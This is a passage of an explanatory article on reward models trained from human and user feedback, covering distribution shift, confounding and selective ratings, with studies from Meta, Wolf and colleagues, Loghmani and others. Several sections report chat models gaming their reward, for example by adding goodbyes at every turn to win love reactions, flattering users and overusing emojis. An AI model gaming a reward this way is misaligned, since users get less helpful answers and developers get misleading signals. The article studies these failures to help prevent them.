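| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

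The reward models were close to guessing on batches they had not trained on, with roughly 55–60% accuracy for static conversations and 50–55% for interactive ones. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points.

Harder comparisons are unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy, because the December reward model predicted the December choices about as well as any others. This argument assumes that the test comparisons were held out from training. Nie and colleagues kept training and evaluation conversations separate for another measurement, but they do not say whether they did so for the table. If the training data included some of the test comparisons, memorisation would exaggerate the gain from adding a batch. Even held-out comparisons may share annotators and conversations with the training data from the same batch.

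The annotators' tastes are also unlikely to have reversed completely. If December's annotators had disliked what September's liked, training on both batches should have made the reward model worse at predicting September's choices, but its accuracy on them rose slightly. Tastes could still have changed along with the material without lowering that accuracy, because a reward model that can recognise December conversations from their content can learn separate preferences for each batch.

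The most informative result in the table is that the September reward model did as badly after one month as after three. If its accuracy fell only because the chat model was gradually diverging from the one in its training data, the loss should grow with time. It looks more as if each batch differed from the training data in its own way, and Nie and colleagues likewise suggest that each one captured "relatively distinct preference patterns". There are many possible reasons. For example, in the versions after the public launch, Meta let characters generate images, first on request and then unprompted. It also revised some of its questions to annotators as new failures appeared. The table is good evidence that a reward model can go out of date quickly, but it does not show that changes in the chat model's responses were the cause.

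Label noise makes the low figures harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Reward models trained on these data agreed with one randomly chosen annotator about 59–60% of the time, hardly better than a baseline without that training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained models reached about 71% and the baseline 67%. A reward model that scores 57% against single labels may therefore be more accurate than that figure suggests.

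Meta could have separated the remaining explanations by having its December annotators judge both September's and December's responses to both months' prompts, and applying the September reward model to all four combinations. If accuracy fell only on the new responses, the cause would be distribution shift. If it fell only on the new prompts, the cause would be the change in prompts. If it fell even on old responses to old prompts, that would indicate that the annotators or their instructions had changed.

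### Four rounds with a rater that never changes

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) held the rater fixed by replacing human raters with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models in training had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from the same pool, and the gold model picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on those choices and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

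KL divergence, the average of log(π/ρ) over the new policy's responses, measures how far the policy had moved from its starting point. In the first round, quality collapsed at a distance of about 200, with the average gold score falling below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero even at large distances, as long as each round's training restarted from the original policy.

This improvement occurred even when the reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. In that setting, the amount of data, the pool of instructions and the rater were the same as in the first round, and only the policy that wrote the responses had changed. This is the cleanest evidence here that distribution shift itself does harm and that fresh responses reduce it, although it is also the only setting with just four seeds.

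Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, especially at distances between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the latest batch. A dataset the same size as the latest batch, drawn equally from every round, did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having more data rather than from the variety of policies that produced it. Developers still have a reason to keep old comparisons, as long as they are not confounded.

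The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Fresh feedback also did not correct a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Larger reward models did better throughout, as the misspecification account predicts, but this could also be because they learn more from the same data.

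Wolf and colleagues also explain why more rounds might never eliminate the problem. Ideally, the process would reach a reward model that stays the same when it is retrained on the responses of a policy optimised against it. The process is guaranteed to move steadily towards such a reward model only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's responses, which is generally not the case in reinforcement learning.

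The simulation probably understates how hard it is to learn from real feedback. Its policy was tiny by current standards, and the gold model is a neural network of the same general type as the reward models trained to imitate it, so it may be easier to imitate than people are. The gold model also never gets better at the job or receives new instructions, as human raters can.

### From lost accuracy to worse responses

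Accuracy on logged comparisons matters less to a developer than whether training against the reward model produces responses that people like. Anthropic's team checked this in 2022 by converting reward scores for successive stages of training into predicted Elo ratings and comparing them with ratings based on crowdworkers' choices. The predictions were much too high.

Part of the error came from the prompts. The team had computed the predictions on conversations written by other models, but in the live tests the models being compared wrote the earlier turns themselves. Applying the reward model to the live conversations removed a significant part of the gap. The team attributed the rest to the reward model's errors on the new responses and to the difficulty of putting pairwise choices on a single scale, as in the three-style example. If a beats b by 2 points and b beats c by 2, a does not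 necessarily beat c by 4.

Meta had a more damaging failure with version 12 of its chat model. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. The reward model for internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a randomised test on users, engagement depth (how active people were if they used the product at all) fell by 2.9%, while engagement breadth (how regularly people used it) barely changed. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overoptimisation, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

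Because Meta assigned users at random, differences between users cannot explain the result. The diagnosis is plausible but is based on only one version. Satisfying annotators and engaging users are also different goals, so a version could improve on one and not the other. Over the whole project, the cycle of retraining worked well. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased both measures of engagement, even though the reward models' accuracy on the next batch was close to chance.

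Training on recent prompts also helped. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a randomised test, the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the older ones. This is good evidence that recency mattered, but not that reward model accuracy was the reason. Each prompt included the conversation so far, so the two sets differed in the chatbot's earlier turns as well as in what users asked.

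Those earlier turns can cause problems even when the reward model makes no errors. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not earn any reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the chat model imitating the style of the conversation it is continuing.

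Studies of direct preference optimisation disagree about how much the source of the responses matters. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline when trained on responses from a different model, aya-3B, and often gained nothing or got slightly worse. When trained on its own responses, it improved in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to the origin of the data rather than its quality, because the effect appears whichever other model supplies the responses. But aya-3B is only a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so its responses may also have been less useful for training.

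*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that a model's own responses were not always the more effective training data. To separate the effect of where responses came from from the effects of their quality and diversity, Zephyr-7B was also trained on responses from a quite different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper concludes that distribution shift is not the only factor in alignment and may not be the main one. Together the two papers suggest that responses from the current model often help, but that a developer should not assume any improvement from them is due to reduced distribution shift.

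### Reward models built from user behaviour

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within 10 minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. They kept the two most reliable models, which predicted continuing and thumbs-up. In a small study, these models' scores correlated strongly with the main reward model's, gave similar win rates between versions, and rose from version 7 to version 12. That made the two models useful for monitoring and for ranking candidate responses.

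The team decided against using them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions that might have improved them. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which rewarded flattery.

Two other problems are closer to confounding. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions by identifying the use without assessing the response. The reward models also relied too much on signs of satisfaction in earlier turns. A happy user may write friendlier messages, receive friendlier replies and click thumbs-up more readily, regardless of the last response's quality. Newer data would not fix either problem,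 because it has the same structure.

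## What happens when users choose the prompt or the moment?

If users decide what to ask and when to rate, each new batch of feedback has the same confounding as the last, and a reward model trained on it will repeat the old mistakes. The effect of this confounding is hard to measure in an ordinary log, because nobody knows how the same people would have judged other responses. Researchers have therefore built or altered datasets to have a known confounder. In several of these experiments, a reward model looked fairly accurate on data like its training data despite having learned something false.

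### Qualities that usually go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first studied a simpler problem, without confounding by users, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They varied the correlation between these two qualities in the training data and used a synthetic reward to decide which response in each pair was better. They then tested the reward models on data like the training data and on data where the correlation was −0.8, so that more truthful responses tended to follow instructions less well.

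As the training correlation became stronger, the reward model's accuracy on familiar data fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. On the reversed data it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, which erased nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have missed the larger drop.

When truthful responses nearly always follow instructions too, the two qualities predict users' preferences about equally well, and only a few training pairs can show which one matters. A developer who can measure both qualities could fix this thin overlap by collecting extra comparisons in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better.

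### When the prompt gives away the objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment does involve confounding, because a person's objective influences both the prompt and the judgement, as expertise does in the example of medical experts and jargon. The experiment uses HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's 2022 data, in which workers either asked for help and judged helpfulness or tried to provoke bad behaviour and judged harmfulness. The objective matters most when helpfulness and safety conflict. If a prompt asks how to pick a lock, someone who wants help will choose the explanation, but someone concerned with safety may choose the refusal.

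The original data contain no judgements of how helpful the replies to provocations were, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used synthetic labels for such missing combinations. This let them vary a parameter, ρ, that controls how often the objective matches the type of prompt. At ρ = 1 they always match, as in the original data. At lower values, the training data include some mismatches, such as a provocation whose replies are judged for helpfulness.

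They compared three architectures. The base model is a single network that takes the objective as an extra input alongside the text. The multihead model first converts the text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then has a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. The adversarial model adds a second network to the multihead design, and this network tries to guess the objective from the representation. Training rewards the shared layers for predicting preferences and for making the second network fail:

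loss for the shared layers = preference loss − λ × loss of the guessing network

The number λ sets how much the second goal counts. This method, called adversarial balancing, serves much the same purpose as weighting the commuter's trips until the bus and the bicycle have the same mix of weather. Without it, the representation can keep a marker of the prompt's type, and each head can learn rules that work only for the prompts it usually receives. Removing the marker forces the heads to rely on features that occur with both types of prompt, so what they learn is more likely to apply to the prompts they rarely receive. However, the type of prompt sometimes does affect which response is better, and balancing can remove that information too.

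Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that this approach can make a reward model more robust. At ρ = 1, however, all three architectures scored below 55% on the combinations missing from training. The helpfulness head had not been trained on any judgements of replies to provocations, so the data did not determine how it should score them. The base model could not separate the effects of the objective and the prompt type, because the two always changed together. Balancing could not help either, because hiding the objective also hid the prompt type, and hiding them does not create the missing judgements. The data had no overlap, and only new judgements of mismatched cases could restore it.

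The experiment was easier than real life because the reward models were given each rater's objective. A chat log rarely records whether a user wanted accuracy or reassurance, and without that a developer doesn't know which head to train. The labels were also synthetic, so accuracy on them partly measures agreement with whatever produced them.

Recording more behaviour won't necessarily reveal what users want. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biased users act exactly like unbiased users in different circumstances, so an observer who sees only their actions can do no better than guess which is which. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for the reasons behind their choices, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* trains a reward model to focus on the features mentioned in such reasons.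 This could work well when people know why they chose, unlike the compar:IA voters who attributed an effect of a response's display to its content.

### Adjusting for the task without breaking the tie

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, also treat the task in HH-RLHF as a recorded confounder, u. They aim for the preference people would have if the developer assigned the prompt and responses, instead of the task determining them:

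P(choose y₁ | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σᵤ P(choose y₁ | x, y₁, y₂, u) × P(u)

The word "do" marks the assignment. To apply the formula, we estimate the preference separately for each task and then average over the tasks. This works if u includes every confounder and each combination of text and task occurs in the data.

The training algorithm instead inserts each task label into the prompt in turn and trains on the same recorded choice each time. A choice a worker made while judging helpfulness therefore also becomes a training example for harmlessness. With unlimited data, the best fit under either label is the unadjusted preference, P(choose y₁ | x, y₁, y₂), which is the confounded quantity the method should remove.

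The results are nonetheless slightly better than those of ordinary direct preference optimisation. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.7 points on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons across three small models, and by 3.1 to 5.9 points on a dataset of Reddit posts, where the confounder was the forum. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests tests of about 256 comparisons and a standard error of roughly 3 points for each figure. For the largest model on HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred the model's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 57.5% of the time, down from 58.2%.

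A larger test of the same kind would not show whether the method removes confounding. The held-out comparisons have the same link between task and judgement as the training data, so a reward model that relies on this link scores better on them. A method that removed the confounding could therefore score worse. The gains could instead come from training on several versions of each prompt, which often makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant details.

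### A greeting that became more popular

People also choose when to post and when to vote. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, studied timing on Academia Stack Exchange, where visitors vote on answers to questions about university life. Answers posted on Mondays had higher average scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions followed a similar weekly pattern, which also tracked the number of views, so Monday's scores were probably higher because the site had more readers early in the week.

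Loghmani added the words "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. Since the votes already existed, the greeting could not have influenced them. Any link between the two had to come from the day:

weekday → greeting

weekday → number of readers → votes

Loghmani then trained a small language model with 360 million parameters in two stages. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate the site's answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learned from pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. This pairing does not remove the effect of the weekday, because the two answers can come from different days.

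| Model | Responses containing "Happy" | Responses containing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised training | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After preference training | 21.2% | 11.8% |

A model that faithfully imitated its training data would use the greeting about one time in seven, and the supervised model used "Happy" at almost exactly that rate. Preference training raised the rate by more than half, even though the greeting won only 958 comparisons and lost 887 in pairs where one answer came from a Monday.

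We can estimate the effect of such a small advantage. Those wins and losses correspond to a Bradley–Terry score of log(958/887), or about 0.077. Under the penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Loghmani set β to 0.1, so the odds of the greeting should grow by a factor of exp(0.77), or about 2.2. That would raise its probability from 13.7% to 26%, not far from the 21.2% observed. With β at 1, the same advantage would raise it to less than 15%. The calculation ignores everything else in the answers, but it suggests that when the penalty is weak, a slight imbalance in the log can make the model use the greeting much more often.

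The imbalance may have been partly luck. If Monday answers had no advantage, a gap at least as wide as 958 to 887 would still occur about one time in ten. Preference training would amplify a chance imbalance in the same way, so this doesn't undermine the result. But the weekly pattern in votes is better evidence of confounding than these pairs are.

The increase in "Monday" is also less certain than the increase in "Happy". In the statistical tests, Loghmani treated 25 runs of each model as independent, although they were five sets of responses from each of five trained models. If all the variation were between trained models, the increase in "Happy" would still be clear, but the increase in "Monday" could be due to chance. The main result is consistent with other work. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) find in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*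 that direct preference optimisation on users' past behaviour tends to amplify spurious correlations caused by confounders.

### Learning from headlines without a comparison

Confounded data can still be useful. The news website Upworthy ran thousands of randomised tests in which it showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how often they clicked. Loghmani used the tests to compare two kinds of training data. The experimental set contained pairs of headlines from the same test with a statistically significant difference in clicks. The observational set contained one randomly chosen headline from each test and its click rate, as if the website had never tried an alternative.

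Both reward models then had to identify the better headline in pairs from randomised tests they had not seen. The measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.82 when trained on experimental data and 0.74 when trained on observational data. The gap stayed about the same across model sizes.

Confounding probably explains some of the gap. Click rates varied from month to month with the news and the audience, so a headline about an election could do well because of its date. But the observational set also had only about a quarter as many headlines, and its reward model was trained to predict a raw click rate. The experimental one was trained to choose between two headlines, which is what the evaluation required. To isolate the effect of confounding, Loghmani could have trained two reward models on the same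 number of headlines with the same objective, one using raw click rates and the other using each headline's difference from the average in its test.

The comparison may also understate the confounding in a real log. Loghmani chose at random which headline to keep, but an editor might save the best headlines for the busiest days. Feedback on chatbots is more like the editor's log, because users and developers don't choose at random.

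Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small so that it relies less on weak patterns. Developers usually choose its strength by checking which setting predicts held-out data best. The best strength was 18,000 on held-out observational data but 50,000 on the randomised pairs. The observational data had the same monthly swings as the training data, so models that learned those swings predicted it better. At 50,000, the model's predictions followed the monthly pattern less closely. Larger models generally needed more regularisation, so a developer who reuses an old setting for a bigger reward model may make the problem worse.

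### Subtracting the confounder

Loghmani's proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a recorded confounder contributed to each outcome and subtracts it before training the reward model. It assumes that the outcome is a sum:

outcome = effect of the text and other features + effect of the confounder + noise

For example, "affordable" may appear in the titles of popular holiday rentals because cheap rentals are popular. If the developer first removes the effect of price, the reward model is less likely to favour the word in a title for a luxury villa.

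The difficult part is estimating the confounder's effect when the confounder and the text vary together. Loghmani uses an instrumental variable, which shifts the confounder and is related to the outcome only through it. Suppose stories about East Coast sports teams are 2 units more popular than stories about West Coast teams and score 0.2 higher on average. If region affects the score only through popularity and has no link to headline quality, each unit of popularity adds 0.1 to the score. Loghmani does not name the instrument behind the published results, so it is hard to judge how easily a developer could find one for real feedback.

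To test the method, Loghmani simulated the performance of sports headlines with a known formula:

performance = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

Sentiment, meaning how positive a headline is, stands in for quality. Popularity is higher for headlines that mention a team, especially one from the East Coast. In the orthogonal simulation, popularity has no built-in link to sentiment. In the entangled simulation, the formula for popularity also subtracts 10.5 times the sentiment, as if bad news drew a larger audience. Each unit of sentiment then adds 1 to performance directly but takes away 1.05 through popularity, for a net effect of −0.05. The raw outcome is therefore slightly worse for more positive headlines, even though the developer should want them.

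The table gives the average sentiment of the headlines each trained model wrote and, in brackets, the number out of 3,000 that mentioned an East Coast team. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.476 and 613.

| Signal for the reward model | Orthogonal simulation | Entangled simulation |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 (466) | 0.881 (466) |
| Raw performance | 0.727 (1,190) | 0.493 (1,119) |
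| Raw performance, with popularity given as text | 0.802 (544) | 0.494 (845) |
| Raw performance, with popularity as a numerical input | 0.822 (499) | 0.521 (808) |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 (531) | 0.850 (490) |

In the orthogonal simulation, training on raw performance taught the model to write positive headlines but also to mention East Coast teams about twice as often. Supplying popularity as an input removed most of the extra mentions and did nearly as well as DeconfoundLM. In the entangled simulation, only DeconfoundLM raised sentiment substantially. A later workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that DeconfoundLM also scored over 16% higher in the entangled simulation than several baselines, including ODIN, a method that separates known nuisance features such as length from the reward.

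Giving the reward model the confounder did little, even though performance is a simple sum of sentiment and popularity, because sentiment in the entangled simulation is almost fully predictable from popularity. A reward model given the popularity and the team's region can predict performance almost perfectly without assessing the headline's tone, so training does little to make it learn about tone. DeconfoundLM avoids this by removing the contribution of popularity first, which leaves only sentiment and noise to predict.

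Whether this subtraction is right depends on why cheerful headlines coincide with low popularity. If sad events cause both gloomy headlines and large audiences, popularity is a confounder and DeconfoundLM gives the correct answer. If a cheerful headline itself drives readers away, the lost popularity is an effect of the headline and the developer should count it. Ignoring sentiment, as the model trained on raw performance does, would then be correct. Both explanations fit the same data, so the developer needs to know something about how the data arose to choose between them.

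The method also assumes that no unrecorded cause links the text to the outcome, and that the confounder adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the text says. The second assumption is reasonable for a busy Monday, which adds votes to every answer. It is less reasonable for the medical experts, because subtracting their average generosity would leave their preference for jargon in the data.

### Tests that break the pattern

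All of these experiments except Le and colleagues' rely on researchers knowing or planting the pattern that might mislead the reward model. Most then test the reward model where that pattern is absent or reversed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested on reversed correlations and missing combinations, and Loghmani used randomised headline tests and a simulation with known sentiment. The Monday experiment checks the model's own responses for a phrase that could not have caused the votes. These are good ways to find out whether confounding can mislead a model, but in most cases the researchers chose how strong the confounding was, so we can't judge from the results how common or severe it is in commercial feedback.

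In real data, a developer first has to discover which patterns to test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for preference models already in use, examining biases such as a preference for longer responses. The models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations, and the paper traced the biases to patterns in the training data. Further training on pairs edited to counteract these patterns reduced the disagreement by 6.9 percentage points, so most of it remained. These patterns are mainly spurious features of responses and may not involve confounding by users, but in either case a developer can't edit or reverse a pattern they haven't noticed.

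Hidden causes are even harder to correct for. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* gives the example of a model that treats the source "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review and fails when most reviews from that source become negative. The paper proposes separating stable features from those that change between settings, and derives conditions under which this is possible. Whether a feedback log meets such conditions depends on how people produced it, and a model's accuracy on more data from the same log can't show whether it does.

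A developer can still test the causes that the log records. If it contains dates and user groups, for example, the developer can leave some combinations of the two out of training and check whether accuracy falls on them. A large drop would suggest confounding, although thin overlap could also cause it. A small drop would be reassuring only about dates and user groups. Upworthy's randomised pairs provide a stronger test, because random assignment breaks the links between a headline and its audience, including links nobody has thought of.

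## What goes wrong when only some responses are rated?

Users rate very few of the responses they read. About 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant receive a "love" reaction (Han, Chen et al., 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). If the rated responses were a random sample, having so few would only make estimates imprecise. But feedback is usually selective: whether users rate a response depends partly on the rating they would give. People who are delighted or annoyed by a response have more reason to rate it than people who find it adequate.

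Assigning responses at random removes confounding but not selective feedback. Suppose a developer shows one response to 10,000 randomly chosen users and 70% are satisfied:

| | Users | Share who click | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 7,000 | 2% | 140 thumbs-up |
| Dissatisfied | 3,000 | 10% | 300 thumbs-down |

Only 32% of the clicks are positive, and adding more users would not change that. A developer who knew the two click rates could correct the estimate by counting each thumbs-up as 50 satisfied users and each thumbs-down as 10 dissatisfied ones. This gives the original 7,000 satisfied and 3,000 dissatisfied users, or 70% satisfied.

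The clicks alone are not enough to determine those rates. The same 140 and 300 clicks could come from 9,000 satisfied users who click at a rate of about 1.6% and 1,000 dissatisfied users who click at 30%. They could also come from 2,000 satisfied users who click at 7% and 8,000 dissatisfied users who click at 3.75%. The log contains two counts, but there are three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two click rates. Any share of satisfied users from 1.4% to 97% is therefore consistent with the log.

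### When selective clicking changes the ranking

For training a reward model, the ranking of responses matters more than the overall level of satisfaction. Let s be the share of users a response satisfies, a the click rate of satisfied users and b that of dissatisfied users. Then

odds of a thumbs-up among clicks = s/(1 − s) × a/b

On the log-odds scale, selective clicking adds log(a/b) (−1.61 in the example) to a response's score. If a/b is the same for every response, all scores fall by the same amount and the ranking stays correct, even when feedback is very selective.

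The ranking can reverse if a/b differs between responses. Suppose a short answer satisfies 80% of users, but only 1% of those satisfied users click, because most leave once they have what they need. A chatty answer satisfies 60%, and 4% of those click. If 10% of dissatisfied users click on either answer, 29% of the short answer's clicks are positive, compared with 38% of the chatty one's. A reward model trained on these clicks would favour the worse answer. Real click rates vary in this way. For example, Meta's users skipped the thumbs-up on clarifying questions.

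### Corrections from recommender systems

Researchers encountered this problem in recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, before chatbots were common. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 survey of people who used Yahoo!'s internet radio. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

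The participants also rated ten songs the researchers had picked at random. They gave far fewer fours and fives to these songs than to the ones they had rated on their own. When someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings usually agreed, so people were not simply stricter in the survey. Some of the difference, though, arose because listeners could steer their station towards music they liked before they decided whether to rate anything.

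Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, proposed correcting such data with propensities, by analogy with medical treatment. Here the propensity P is the probability that a given user's rating of a given item appears in the log. To estimate how far a recommender's predictions are from people's true ratings, they used

average error = (1/N) × sum over the observed ratings of (error / P)

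N is the number of user-item pairs, rated or not. A rating with a 1 in 20 chance of appearing counts 20 times when it appears and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

In a simulation with known propensities, one recommender mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first and 0.026 for the second. The simulated users rarely rated films they disliked, so the unweighted average over observed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse recommender look better. The propensity-weighted average recovered both true figures.

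With real data, a researcher has to estimate the propensities. If people's opinions affect whether they rate, Schnabel and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

The log provides everything except P(r stars), the share of all ratings that would be r stars if everyone rated everything. Estimating this share requires a small random sample in which people rate whatever they receive. In the click example, if a survey found that 70% of users were satisfied, the estimated click rate for satisfied users would be 0.318 × 0.044 / 0.70 = 0.02, which is correct.

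The alternative is to predict the propensities from recorded features, such as a user's age or whether the shop promoted an item. This needs no random sample, but it misses any effect of opinion that the features don't capture.

Schnabel and colleagues tested both approaches on randomly chosen items. On the Yahoo! data, where they used Bayes' rule, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On Coat, a new dataset in which 290 crowdworkers rated coats from a simulated web shop, they used recorded features, and weighting reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09. The larger gain on the Yahoo! data may be partly due to the roughly 2,700 random ratings they used to estimate the propensities. The unweighted method didn't have these ratings, so it couldn't account for how low typical ratings were.

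Applying the method to chatbots would require a more detailed survey, because the Bayes' rule version assumes one click rate for each level of satisfaction, whatever the item. To correct for the lack of thumbs-ups on clarifying questions, a developer would need enough random ratings to estimate click rates for those questions separately.

Later datasets are much larger, but they usually randomise what people see, not whether they rate it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, list the main ones and add their own, from the Chinese video app Kuaishou:

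| Dataset | Feedback on randomly chosen items | Who decides whether feedback exists |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 54,000 song ratings | Researchers asked for every rating |
| Coat | 4,640 coat ratings | Researchers asked for every rating |
| Open Bandit | 2.7 million records of whether users clicked | Users |
| KuaiRand | 1.2 million video showings with 12 signals | Users for likes, the app for viewing time |

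To create KuaiRand, Gao and colleagues inserted random videos into people's feeds for two weeks. This removed the recommender's influence on what people saw, but people still chose whether to press "like". Viewing time doesn't have this problem, because the app records it for every video. If a developer randomly assigns users to model versions and counts their thumbs-ups, the data have the same problem as KuaiRand's likes. To get data like Yahoo!'s, the developer would have to ask users to rate randomly chosen responses, and even then some would decline.

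### Counting no reaction as a negative

Many kinds of feedback, such as a love reaction or copying a response, can only be positive. Developers must then decide how to treat responses that receive no feedback. Han and colleagues at Meta labelled a message 1 if it received a love reaction and 0 otherwise, and trained a reward model on a million examples. Such a model estimates the share of users who both love a message and react to it.

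Across ten chat models, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of love reactions in randomised tests. The team then used it as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the heaviest weighting they tried, love reactions rose by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

The chat model also learned to say goodbye more often, because users often give a love reaction as they leave. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. After training, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, since users seldom give them a love reaction, and filtering the training data barely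 helped.

Because Meta assigned users at random, we can be confident that the training caused the extra love reactions. But these reactions are weak evidence that users were more satisfied, because people tend to react when the model says goodbye, and the trained model says goodbye more often. The 0.95 correlation has the same limitation, since it measures how well the reward model predicts reactions rather than satisfaction. A developer would need to ask a random sample of users for ratings to tell whether users were more satisfied or only reacted more often.

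### ImplicitRM

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM that treats a missing reaction as ambiguous. They use copying as their example and write

Y = Y* · T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the response, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on a response like this one, and Y is 1 if the log records a copy. This gives four groups, and only one of them produces a copy:

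| Group | Likes the response (Y*) | Inclined to act (T) | Copy in the log (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates p, the probability that a user likes the response, and later serves as the reward model. The other estimates t, the probability that the user is inclined to act. Training repeats three steps:

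1. Estimate p and t for each response in a batch.
2. For each response without a copy, use p and t to calculate the probability of each of the three remaining groups. For "positive and passive", it is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).
3. Treat these probabilities as fixed labels and adjust both networks to fit them better.

If p is 0.6 and t is 0.5, an uncopied response has a 43% chance of being "positive and passive", so the preference network trains on a label of 0.43 for it, where Meta's approach would use 0. Copied responses get a label of 1.

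Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that the loss it minimises equals, on average, the loss a developer would get from users' true preferences. This condition is hard to meet because the group probabilities come from the same two networks still being trained.

The copies determine only the product pt. If users copy 30% of responses of some kind, then p = 0.6 and t = 0.5 fit the log, but so do p = 0.3 and t = 1. The training steps leave either pair unchanged. With the first pair, the average label for the preference network is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.6, which the network already predicts. With the second pair, every uncopied response gets a label of 0, so the average is 0.3, which also matches the prediction. More copies would not show which pair is right. That requires other information, such as knowing that people's inclination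 to copy depends only on the type of task.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with explicit ratings, converted the ratings to "like" or "dislike", and hid some of the likes. They then measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every missing reaction as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
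| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse-propensity weighting is a correction borrowed from recommender systems. Doubly robust methods combine this weighting with predictions of the missing ratings, and they are unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but SelectMix had a lower mean absolute error on two of them. The weighting methods were at a disadvantage because they need explicit ratings, so the researchers had to label missing reactions as dislikes.

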